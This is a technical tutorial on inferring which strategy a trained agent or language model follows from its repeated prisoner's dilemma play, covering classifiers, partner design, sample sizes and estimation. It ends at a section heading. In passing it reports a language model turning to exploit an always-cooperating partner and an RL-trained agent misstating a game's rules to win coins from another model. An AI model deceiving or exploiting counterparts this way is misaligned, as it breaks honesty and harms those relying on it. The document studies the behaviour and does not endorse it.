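# Inferring the strategy a trained agent implements from its repeated-game play

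## What a strategy is, and what an observer of a trained agent can see

Strategy inference means trying to work out, from a player's moves in a repeated game, which rule the player follows. Experimental economists do this with people who play for money in laboratories. The same question now arises for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward, and for language models asked to pick moves. No programmer wrote the rule such an agent follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it.

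Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns 3 (the reward, R). If both defect, each earns 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator earns 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 a round each, so a pair does best by cooperating throughout.

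Repetition matters because players can base their next move on earlier ones. In many studies, the players do not know which round is the last. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that, for a risk-neutral player, this is equivalent to discounting future payoffs by δ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, uses the payoffs above to work out how large δ must be for steady cooperation to be a best reply, which depends on the partner's rule. The threshold is 1/2 against a partner who answers one defection with permanent defection. If the partner instead copies the player's last move, δ must reach 2/3, because below that the player earns more by alternating between defection and cooperation.

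### Records, policies and strategies

A record of play lists the moves two players made. The trained agent's moves come from its policy, which maps what the agent has observed to its next action and is held fixed while someone studies it. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of cooperating, for every possible history of the game, including histories that never occurred. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) also defines a strategy as a function from histories to actions.

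A record of play shows only a small part of a strategy. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^m possible histories after m rounds, and a complete specification needs a cooperation probability for each of them, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes. A ten-round game has one history before the first move, four before the second, and so on up to 262,144 before the tenth, for a total of 349,525. One game shows what the agent did at only ten of them. If all ten rounds were mutual cooperation, the record could have come from an agent that always cooperates or from one that would have retaliated at the first defection, so the two are observationally equivalent on that record.

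Garrido-Merchán lists "behavioural strategy" and "policy" as the game-theory and machine-learning names for the same object. It still helps an observer to distinguish the two terms. The policy is a concrete artefact, with stored numbers and a particular form of input, and the strategy is a description of what it does. Two agents with quite different stored numbers can implement the same strategy. A fixed policy can still produce behaviour that changes a great deal within one game.

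In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter language model the payoffs and the last ten rounds as text and had it play thirty rounds against a partner that always cooperated. In the game they display, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Its weights were the same in rounds 7 and 8; only the history in the prompt had grown. An observer who stopped after seven rounds would have seen only cooperation, which would have been a poor guide to round 8.

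### Six named strategies

Since nobody can write out a probability for every history, researchers usually start with strategies that depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four last-round states. A last-round state is the pair of moves from the previous round, with the agent's own move first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the partner defected.

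| Strategy | First move | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (AllC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (AllD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-Grim (average of human players) | varies | about 0.9 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |

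TFT cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. We can picture it as a machine with two internal states, "friendly", in which it cooperates, and "retaliating", in which it defects. It starts in "friendly". After each round it goes to "friendly" if the partner cooperated and to "retaliating" if the partner defected. Grim trigger has the same two states but never leaves "retaliating" once it enters it.

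The memory-one version of grim trigger matches the textbook version only while the agent makes no mistakes. After any defection the vector prescribes D, and the agent's own defection prevents the state from returning to CC, so the punishment lasts forever. But if both players then cooperate by accident in the same round, the state is CC again and the vector prescribes cooperation, while textbook grim trigger still prescribes defection.

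WSLS repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1), so it depends on its own last move as well as its partner's. Reactive strategies depend only on the partner's last move and can be described by two probabilities, p of cooperating after the partner cooperates and q of cooperating after the partner defects. Written as (p, q), AllC is (1, 1), AllD is (0, 0) and TFT is (1, 0). *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines p − q as the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for TFT and 0 for both AllC and AllD, even though AllC, like TFT, always cooperates after its partner cooperates.

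Semi-Grim comes from data on people. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, re-analysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments and found average responses close to the last row of the table in nearly every treatment. He calls the pattern non-reciprocal because people cooperated about equally often after CD, when only their partner had defected, and after DC, when only they had. The label depends on that comparison, since with the agent's own move held fixed the numbers do differ with the partner's move, 0.9 against 0.3. Backhaus and Breitmoser, in *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), found two types of cooperator who both continue in roughly this way and differ mainly in how willing they are to cooperate at the start, so the table has no single first move for Semi-Grim.

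Economists disagree about whether this is the right description of human play. Kasberger and colleagues attribute most human cooperation to grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Breitmoser replied to earlier findings of that kind that people who randomise after CD and DC will produce records that look like a mix of deterministic strategies, and that the apparent mix will vary by chance.

The first-move column matters because the same four responses can produce different play depending on the first move. Wang and Lin mention a strategy called Repeat, with responses (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own last move. It therefore behaves as AllC if its first move is C and as AllD if its first move is D. Kasberger and colleagues found a similar case in trained agents. Some had the four responses of grim trigger, but training had left them in a last-round state other than CC, from which those responses lead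 to immediate and permanent defection, so they counted these agents as AllD.

### The agents

The simplest trained agent in this literature is a table of action values. Kasberger and colleagues study agents of this kind, trained by Q-learning. With one round of memory the table has four rows, one for each last-round state, and two columns, C and D. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total payoff from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, earns the payoff π and finds itself in state s′, the learning rule changes that one entry:

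new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is taken over the two actions available in s′. During training, the agent sometimes picks a move at random to try alternatives, but less often as training proceeds. Kasberger and colleagues then freeze the table and let the pair play 1,000 more rounds. The agent's response in each row is the action whose column has the larger entry.

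One should not guess an agent's strategy from its training partner's, because the two can differ. Garrido-Merchán observes that a fixed tit-for-tat partner turns the game into an ordinary decision problem with two states, since only the agent's own last move, C or D, matters. With δ = 0.8, if the last move was C, cooperating from now on is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.6. If the last move was D, cooperating from now on is worth 0 + 0.8 × 15 = 12, while defecting once more before returning to cooperation is worth 1 + 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 10.6. Cooperation is therefore worth more in all four rows of the table, and an agent that learns these values perfectly implements AllC.

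When both sides learn, the results are harder to predict. In the treatments most favourable to cooperation, Kasberger and colleagues' agents often learned either WSLS or a rule that cooperates only after mutual defection, which humans in their data never played. Two agents using this second rule alternate between CC and DD forever. When the researchers instead rematched agents within groups of ten after each game, that rule vanished and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The results also depend on how the agents learn. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 account of surprising behaviour in AI systems, reports that ordinary trained agents defected continuously, while agents trained with LOLA, a method that takes account of the partner's learning, arrived at tit-for-tat.

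Other agents replace the table with a neural network. Those in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) estimate action values using a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes. A network that receives only the last round as input and carries nothing over between rounds can implement only memory-one strategies, so its responses to the four possible inputs describe it completely. A recurrent network keeps an internal state between rounds, so it may respond differently to the same last round depending on what came earlier. Garrido-Merchán warns that comparing cooperation rates between the two kinds of network measures differences in what the agents can remember, not in how they learn.

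A language model receives the history as text, and the observer has to count the whole prompt as part of what the model observes. Some researchers use models as their developers released them. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), four commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, play ten rounds with the payoffs used here against TFT, AllC, AllD, a random player and copies of themselves. Other researchers first train the model on games by reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a model that learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way.

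### Three levels of access

What an observer can conclude depends on how much access they have to the agent. With the least access, the observer has only logs of finished games against partners someone else chose. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) works from such logs of language-model agents. It trains a classifier on artificial games played by TFT, AllC, AllD and WSLS, then applies it to the logs. The main analysis keeps only the cases where the classifier gives one strategy a probability above 0.9. That probability compares only these four strategies, so any label given to an agent playing grim trigger would be wrong, even at high confidence.

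Logs of self-play, in which an agent plays a copy of itself or a partner trained with it, are especially weak evidence about either player's strategy. Garrido-Merchán points out that the payoff in such a game is a property of the pair. Two agents that each earn 3 in every round may both be AllC, both be TFT, or be one of each.

An observer who can play against the agent can choose its partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models against 13 scripted strategies. These include the familiar ones, a "suspicious" tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, and a "gradual" rule that punishes with longer and longer runs of defection. Every model faces the same scripts, so a difference in play between two models cannot come from one having a more adaptable partner. A scripted defector also produces histories that self-play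 between cooperators never reaches. The observer still sees only the histories that the two players' moves jointly produce.

The highest level of access lets an observer query the policy, by presenting a history that nobody has played and reading off the response, or open it and inspect the stored numbers. For a memory-one table, this is enough to identify the strategy. There are 2^4 = 16 possible rows of deterministic responses, and Kasberger and colleagues read each agent's row directly. But complete access to a policy does not by itself produce a short description of it. With two rounds of memory there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible response rules, and with three rounds there are 2^64. At that point they gave up classifying by hand and turned to the statistical methods that economists use on people, although they had every number in every table.

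Examining a language model's reasoning as it plays can give evidence about why a move changed, which a log of moves does not contain. Das and Dube interrupted their model's written reasoning after each sentence and measured the probability it assigned to each type of partner and to each move. In a round against AllC, the probability of defecting rose sharply soon after the model concluded that its partner always cooperated. This method required a model with openly available weights, and the evidence covers only the histories they examined.

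### Why the difference matters with a new partner

Anyone about to deploy an agent with new partners needs to know the parts of its strategy that past play may not have revealed. AllC and TFT both cooperate fully with a cooperator, and each earns 3 a round. But over ten rounds against AllD, AllC earns 0 and its partner earns 50, while TFT cooperates only in the first round and earns 9 to its partner's 14. WSLS earns 5 to its partner's 30, less than TFT, because it tries cooperation again after every mutual defection.

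This also matters when the partner is not a fixed defector, because a partner that adapts can discover that an agent cooperates unconditionally. Das and Dube's model did so at round 8. With the payoffs used here, seven rounds of cooperation followed by 23 of defection would earn the model 136 against AllC, which would get 21. The same moves against TFT would earn the model 48 and TFT 43, whereas cooperating to the end would have earned each of them 90. Trained agents also exploit their partners in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In a coin-splitting game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, an agent trained by reinforcement learning misstated the rules about which player held the stronger hand. Its partner, a fixed GPT-5 nano model, accepted the claim and the division of coins that went with it.

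## Collecting play that can tell strategies apart

Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit AllC, TFT, grim trigger and WSLS equally well. All nine responses in such a record follow CC, so they are evidence about p_CC but not the other three probabilities, and more games like it would not help. To tell the four strategies apart, an observer needs games in which the partner sometimes defects and, for some comparisons, games in which the agent also defects.

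### Matching a record against a list

The simplest way to see which strategies fit a record is to check it move by move. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, do this for ten-round games that language models played against copies of themselves. For each round, they compare the agent's move with the one a strategy prescribes given the previous round's outcome. A strategy fits if it matches the agent's move in all ten rounds. Counting the rounds that don't match instead gives the agent's distance from the nearest strategy. The strategies they check are AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS.

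This lookup involves no learning or tolerance setting. It returns a set of strategies because several can fit the same record. Han and colleagues call a record "deduced" if exactly one strategy fits, "ambiguous" if several do, and "unmatched" if none does.

With only four strategies, we can work out which records are ambiguous. AllD is the only one that opens with defection, so a record that fits AllD fits none of the others. AllC differs from TFT and WSLS in the round after the partner's first defection, so a record of unbroken cooperation is ambiguous exactly when the partner cooperated in each of the first nine rounds. TFT and WSLS differ from each other in the round after the agent's own first defection.

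Han and colleagues have 24,000 records from six models, two from each game. Summing over their labels gives about 23% deduced, 17.5% ambiguous and 60% unmatched. The agent cooperated in every round in about 6,840 records, and in about 4,170 of those (61%), its partner had not defected by round nine. In those 4,170 records, the lookup cannot distinguish unconditional cooperation from TFT or WSLS, and it could not have excluded grim trigger if that had been on the list.

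A unique match can still be wrong. If an agent cooperates until its partner defects in round 3, after which both defect to the end, TFT is the only strategy on this list that fits, but grim trigger, which is not on the list, would fit just as well. A unique match can also depend on a single move. If the partner defects only in round 9 and the agent cooperates throughout, the lookup returns AllC solely because of the agent's move in round 10. A TFT agent that trembled in that round would have left the same record.

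### Classifiers and human readers

Exact matching leaves most records without a label, so Han and colleagues add a trained classifier, a small recurrent neural network (an LSTM) that processes the ten rounds in order. They trained it entirely on artificial games in which the four strategies played random opponents and each prescribed move had a 0% or 5% chance of being flipped (the noise level). The network correctly classified 98.5% of artificial games held back from training, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 93.6% at 10% noise and 81.1% at 20%, both levels absent from training.

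Those accuracies apply to games against random opponents, which the language models did not play. An opponent that flips a fair coin each round will cooperate in all of the first nine rounds in only one of 512 games. The training games therefore hardly ever include such an opening, yet it accounts for nearly all the ambiguous records, which make up 17.5% of the real data. After such an opening, AllC, TFT and WSLS make the record equally probable, so there is no evidence for ranking them. The network has to rank them anyway, and it ranked AllC first. Ambiguous records account for 36.9% of all AllC labels.

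Han and colleagues say that their labels show which strategy a record most resembles but do not identify the strategy a model is running. This caution is justified because 94.6% of the TFT labels and 97.1% of the WSLS labels went to records that no strategy on the list fits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano also departed from the nearest strategy in an average of 2.07 and 2.12 rounds out of ten, respectively, slightly above the highest noise level at which the researchers tested the classifier.

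*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025) keeps a game only if both players' labels have a probability above 0.9. Its LSTM was about 94% accurate on games with 5% noise and handled noise better than the simpler classifiers it tested. The threshold should remove many records that resemble none of the listed strategies, but a classifier can assign a probability above 0.9 on very little evidence.

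Suppose it computes probabilities correctly for 5% noise and starts with no preference among the strategies. An agent cooperates in all ten rounds, and its partner defects once, in the middle. The agent's next move, cooperation, has probability 0.95 under AllC and 0.05 under both TFT and WSLS. The three strategies agree about every other round, and AllD is practically excluded. The probability of AllC is therefore

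0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.905,

so one response is enough to pass the threshold. If the agent's real noise level were 20%, the same calculation would give 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The confidence thus depends heavily on a noise level that someone chose when generating the training games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also applies a rule-based check that lists every strategy consistent with a record, because a classifier that outputs one label cannot show that several fit.

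People who read records have biases too. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) showed 46 people nine records of ten rounds each. They asked them to draw a finite-state machine, with at most five states, for the strategy most likely to have produced one player's moves. Participants earned $2 for each round their machine got right on one randomly picked record, plus $5 if that machine exactly matched another participant's.

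They did well when the record was informative. In one, the partner mixed cooperation and defection while the player cooperated throughout, and 40 of the 46 drew AllC. When several strategies fitted, they tended to see punishment:

- One record fitted both grim trigger and "count four", which cooperates four times and then defects whatever the partner does. Grim trigger got 23 answers and count four got 4.
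- Another fitted grim trigger, TFT and count four, which got 21, 11 and 1.
- A third fitted only grim trigger and TFT, which got 18 and 12.
- When each of those three strategies had one error in the record, grim trigger got 7 answers, TFT 6 and count four none.

Some participants inferred punishment even where the timing made it impossible. In one game, the player stopped cooperating in round 4, the same round the partner first defected. Since players move simultaneously, the player could not have been reacting. Seventeen people correctly drew "count three", but 12 drew grim trigger. The $5 bonus rewarded people for drawing what they expected others to draw, so all these numbers may partly reflect guesses about other participants. Still, a researcher who looks through transcripts for signs of retaliation could easily make the same mistake.

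### Keeping the agent fixed

Analysis cannot recover a response that the record doesn't contain, so most of the effort has to go into collecting better play. First, a single policy must produce all the play. To ensure this with a Q-learning agent, the observer switches off learning and random exploration. With a language model, the observer has to fix the model version, the sampling temperature, the prompt and the amount of history the prompt includes.

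It can be hard to fix the version of a commercial model. Four of the six model identifiers that Han and colleagues used contain a date, but the other two do not, so the provider could point them to a newer build without notice. One of the undated models was also marked as a preview, so the researchers moved its results to an appendix. They collected their data between 2 August and 5 September 2026 but did not record the times of individual requests, so nobody can check whether a model changed partway through. They repeated four payoff settings for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its cooperation rates moved by at most 0.038. Other studies can run the same kind of check with little effort by repeating an early batch at the end of data collection.

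The prompt matters at least as much. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten multipliers Han and colleagues tried. Qwen3 cooperated in about 7% of rounds when the prompt described it as cooperative and in about 80% when the prompt described it as selfish. Someone who pooled the two sets of games would see an overall rate of 43.5% and might conclude that Qwen3 chooses almost at random. For inferring a strategy, each prompt defines a separate policy and needs its own data.

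### Coding moves as cooperation and defection

The next step is to decide which moves count as C and which as D. These labels can be reversed by mistake even when there are only two actions. Han and colleagues' prompt describes a criminal interrogation and lists penalties. If both players choose Option A, each gets 6; if both choose Option B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. A player who wants a low penalty always does better with A, so A is defection. If the same numbers were rewards, B would always be better and A would be the cooperative move. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses the same matrix and codes A as defection, but describes the payoffs with the ordering that applies to rewards.

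The same confusion can arise with a model. The Arabic and Chinese versions of the prompt list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. An agent that followed this literally by picking the largest numbers would choose B every time, and its log would look exactly like AllC. Han and colleagues kept the wording so that their data would match an earlier protocol, and they avoid attributing differences between the five versions to language alone. They also think the interrogation story may explain why Qwen3 and Grok cooperated less under the "cooperative" persona, since a prisoner can cooperate with an accomplice or with the police.

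Unusable replies also need a code. When Han and colleagues could not read a choice in a model's answer, they asked again up to twice and then recorded defection. They point out that this can only lower the measured cooperation rate. It is more of a problem for inferring a strategy, because each such entry looks like an unprovoked defection and the partner may respond to it. They set the highest acceptable rate of these entries at 2%. At that rate, an agent that always meant to cooperate would fail to match AllC in 18% of ten-round games (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). The detailed logs for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contain no such entries in 40,000 decisions, but the researchers did not keep these logs for the other models. It is safer to mark these moves in the data and leave them out when estimating the agent's responses, while keeping them in the history that both players saw.

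Games with more players or more actions require the observer to choose how to code the moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* includes a public goods game in which three players each put 10 into a shared pool or keep it. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally. Contributing is naturally C and keeping is D, but with two partners, the agent's own last move and the number of other contributors make six states instead of four. An observer could reduce these to four by counting the others as cooperating only if both contributed. But an agent that contributes whenever at least one other player did in the last round would then seem inconsistent after a "defection", because that code covers both one other contributor and none.

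Coding graded actions as cooperation (C) or defection (D) can hide an agent's response to its partner. Suppose two agents can each contribute from 0 to 10, and an observer codes 5 or more as C and anything less as D. Both agents start at 8 and then always give one less than the other gave last time, stopping at 0. Each contributes 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, which is coded as CCCCDDDDDD. This record matches count four, a strategy that cooperates four times and then defects whatever the partner does, although every contribution after the first depended on the partner's. With a cut-off of 3, the same play would match count six. An observer who keeps the original amounts can recode them with several cut-offs and see whether the inferred strategy changes.

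### Choosing partners that reach every state

A partner's moves determine which strategies a game can separate. Cusson and Engle-Warnick used the same partner sequence, CCCDCDDCCD, in six of their nine records, and it separates strategies well. Without errors, the familiar strategies would respond to it as follows.

| Strategy | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| AllC | C C C C C C C C C C |
| TFT | C C C C D C D D C C |
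| Grim trigger | C C C C D D D D D D |
| WSLS | C C C C D D C D D D |
| AllD | D D D D D D D D D D |

All the strategies except AllD cooperate through round 4, when the partner first defects. In round 5, AllC still cooperates and the others defect. The partner cooperates in round 5, so TFT returns to cooperation in round 6 while grim trigger and WSLS keep defecting. The partner defects in round 6, and after this mutual defection (DD), WSLS cooperates in round 7 while grim trigger still defects. Count four makes the same moves as grim trigger throughout this game. A second game in which the partner first defects in round 2 would tell them apart, because grim trigger would defect from round 3 and count four would cooperate through round 4.

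A fixed sequence like this is enough for an agent that never makes errors and follows a strategy on the list. For an agent that randomises, the observer needs repeated visits to each state. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Malik, 2020) gives the standard way to calculate how often these visits will occur, using a 4 × 4 table of the probabilities of moving from each last-round state to the next. For example, the partner sees the state CD as DC, so both players cooperate next with probability p_CD × q_DC, where p and q are the agent's and the partner's probabilities of cooperating after each state. Applying the table round after round gives the expected number of visits to each state.

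The next table does this for one game of 1,000 rounds. The agent trembles in 1% of rounds. In self-play, its partner follows the same strategy and trembles at the same rate. The coin-flipping partner cooperates with probability 1/2 regardless of what has happened. The table uses the memory-one version of grim trigger.

| Agent | Partner | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | Self-play | 980 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
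| AllC | Coin-flipper | 495 | 495 | 5 | 5 |
| TFT | Self-play | 281 | 244 | 244 | 232 |
| TFT | Coin-flipper | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Grim trigger | Self-play | 54 | 10 | 10 | 926 |
| Grim trigger | Coin-flipper | 11 | 11 | 489 | 489 |
| WSLS | Self-play | 961 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| WSLS | Coin-flipper | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Self-play is informative about TFT because two TFT players keep copying each other's errors. It reveals little about AllC, because an AllC agent faces only about ten partner defections in 1,000 rounds of self-play, compared with about 500 against a coin-flipper. The coin-flipper's moves also don't depend on anything the agent did, which helps when testing whether the partner's move caused the agent's response.

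Even against the coin-flipper, an AllC agent defects only by accident. It reaches DC and DD about five times each in 1,000 rounds, which reveals almost nothing about how it would behave after its own defection. To learn that, the experimenter has to replace some of the agent's moves. If the experimenter flips 20% of them at random and shows the agent the flipped moves as part of the history, the expected visits to CC, CD, DC and DD become 400, 400, 100 and 100. The log then has to contain both the move the agent chose, which is the response to estimate, and the move that was played, which defines the next state.

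Grim trigger, by contrast, soon starts to defect against a coin-flipper and then rarely returns to CC. Flipping 20% of its moves raises the visits to CC and CD in 1,000 rounds from about 11 each to about 145 each. Starting new games also helps. One hundred ten-round games without any flips give about 100 visits to each. New games are essential if the agent follows the textbook version of grim trigger, which never chooses to cooperate again once it has started punishing.

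Relying on coin-flippers alone also has a drawback. The best reply to a partner that ignores you is to defect in every round, and some agents may work this out. Das and Dube's model did so against AllC, and another model could do the same against a random partner. The observer would then have little data on how the agent treats partners that respond. One compromise is a TFT partner that flips its move in 20% of rounds. An AllC agent would meet about 200 defections from it in 1,000 rounds, and the partner would still respond to the agent most of the time. It seems sensible to use both kinds of partner and compare the results.

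Even a large data set can contain few examples of some states. Han and colleagues collected 40 self-play games for each combination of model, payoff scale and prompt language, so each combination had 720 responses to a previous round. When they estimated cooperation rates by previous-round state, they dropped the 38 of 250 combinations in which some state occurred fewer than thirty times.

### How many rounds and how many games

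The precision of a conditional cooperation rate depends on the number of visits to the state or event it is conditioned on, not the total number of rounds. If the true rate is p and there are n independent visits, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p = 1/2. In self-play, the AllC agent's partner defects about 10 times, so the standard error of the agent's cooperation rate after a defection can be as high as 0.16. With the coin-flipper, n is about 500 and the standard error is at most 0.022. With the TFT partner that flips 20% of its moves, n is about 200 and the standard error is at most 0.035.

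AllC's cooperation rate after defections is close to 1, so its actual standard error would be smaller, but the observer does not know this beforehand. An agent with a true rate of 0.74 would still cooperate after all ten of ten defections about one time in twenty. With 500 defections, an agent would need a true rate of 0.994 to have the same chance of cooperating after all of them.

One hundred visits to a state bring the standard error down to 0.05 or less. Measuring an AllC agent's response to a partner's defection this precisely would take about 10,000 rounds of self-play, but only about 200 rounds against the coin-flipper. Rules with longer memories require more rounds. There are 16 possible two-round histories, so 1,000 evenly spread rounds give about 62 visits to each and a standard error of up to 0.063. With 64 possible three-round histories, the same 1,000 rounds give about 16 visits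 to each, and the standard error can reach 0.13.

These formulas assume independent responses, but responses within a game often depend on each other. Qwen3 either cooperated in every round or defected in every round in 60% of its records. If an agent settles into one pattern at the start of each game, 100 games of ten rounds contain closer to 100 independent observations than 1,000. Han and colleagues account for this by resampling whole games, keeping both players and all ten rounds together, when they compute their uncertainty. Repeated games also have to differ in some way, because a deterministic agent that meets the same scripted partner twice will play the same game twice and the second game will add no information.

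With a fixed number of rounds, the choice between many short games and fewer long ones depends on what is still unknown. Each game gives only one opening move, so an observer needs about 100 games to estimate the first-move probability with a standard error of at most 0.05. Short games can miss late changes, such as the switch to defection in Das and Dube's model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* acknowledges that its ten-round games may be too short, cites research suggesting that people are still mostly learning in games of under 25 rounds, and proposes games of more than 100. The models in that study, like those in Han and colleagues' study, were also told when the game would end. A player who knows this has a reason to defect in the last round whatever its earlier strategy, so an observer should either hide the end or analyse the final rounds separately.

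Cost is often not the main obstacle to collecting play from language models. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 ten-round games for each model, which took 40,000 decisions and cost between $3.68 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok 4.20 at list prices. Using a scripted partner would give about twice as many rounds for the same money, because the partner needs no model calls.

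## Estimating a memory-one strategy

Once an agent has played enough games, the simplest description to fit is the memory-one vector. Estimating its five probabilities takes little more than counting. It is harder to decide how much to trust the estimates, and how to interpret them if the agent remembers more than one round.

### Counting responses

For every round from round 2 onwards in each game, the observer records the last-round state and whether the agent then cooperated. For each state, the cooperation rate is the number of cooperative responses divided by the number of visits. For example, an agent that plays 20 games of 11 rounds makes 20 first moves and 200 responses.

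| Situation | Visits | Cooperated | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| CC | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| CD | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| DC | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| DD | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The first move has its own row because it follows no last-round state.

These rates are maximum-likelihood estimates. If the agent cooperates with probability p after some state, the probability of a particular sequence with k cooperations in n visits is p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), which is largest at p = k/n. One version of the learning agent in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also uses maximum likelihood to estimate its partner's policy from the partner's moves, and keeps refitting to the most recent data because the partner is learning too. When the policy is a table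 of probabilities, the estimate for each state is again k/n.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For a rate p̂ from n visits, the two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The more familiar interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for rates of 0 or 1, which are common among trained agents. If an agent cooperated on 50 of 50 visits, that interval would have no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.93 to 1. The difference matters in long games because if two agents each cooperate after CC with probability 0.93, their runs of mutual cooperation last only about seven rounds on average.

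Both formulas treat visits as independent. Suppose the 40 visits to DC came from eight games with five visits each, and the agent always cooperated after DC in six of those games and never in the other two. The rate is still 0.75, but there are only eight independent observations, so the standard error is 0.15 instead of 0.07.

Resampling whole games, as Han and colleagues do, allows for this. The observer draws 20 games at random from the original 20, with replacement, then adds up the counts and recalculates the rates. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates for each state form the interval. But if the agent never defected after CC, no resample will contain such a defection, and the interval again has no width. It therefore seems safest to report the wider of the resampled and Wilson intervals.

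If the agent never visited a state, its cooperation rate there has no estimate, and the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1. Some methods add one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to every state, which would give an unvisited state a rate of 0.5 based entirely on the imaginary moves. That rate can be useful to an agent that has to act on some number, but an observer should leave the cell blank and, if possible, collect play that reaches the state.

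If that isn't possible, the observer can still work out how much the gap matters. Against AllD, an agent is always in CD or DD, and in the long run it cooperates in a share of rounds equal to

p_DD / (1 − p_CD + p_DD).

With the rates in the table, the share is 0.5/1.2, or 42%. If the agent had never visited DD, the observer could only bound the share between 0 (if p_DD = 0) and 59% (if p_DD = 1).

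### Keeping only the partner's last move

When data are scarce, the observer can fit a reactive strategy by merging CC with DC and CD with DD. In the example, the agent cooperated after 120 of its partner's 140 cooperations, so p = 0.86, and after 22 of 60 defections, so q = 0.37. The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, is 0.49, with a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.63 if the responses are independent.

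If the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds, a reactive agent cooperates in a share q + r·y in the long run. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* uses this relation to work out when it pays to cooperate with such an agent. In that paper's version of the game, a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b. Each extra cooperation brings back r·b, so a player gains by cooperating more whenever its partner's r is above c/b. Most of the paper's simulations set c/b to 1/2, and an interval of 0.36 to 0.63 for r would not show whether the agent is above or below that threshold. The threshold does not carry over exactly to the payoffs used here, because a player gives up 2 by cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects.

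Dropping the agent's own move changes some forecasts only modestly. The reactive fit predicts 37% cooperation against AllD, compared with 42% from the full vector, and 86% against AllC, compared with 88%. But an agent that follows WSLS and visits the four states equally often has p = q = 0.5 and r = 0, the same as an agent that flips a coin, even though the last round completely determines each of its moves.

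A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the simpler, reactive model is acceptable. The test statistic is twice the difference between the memory-one model's log-likelihood and the reactive model's, which in the example is 2 × (−93.30 + 96.85) = 7.1. Because the memory-one model has two more parameters, the statistic would exceed 6.0 in only 5% of data sets if the agent ignored its own last move. The result is some evidence against the reactive model, although dependence within games would weaken it.

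### Testing whether one round of memory is enough

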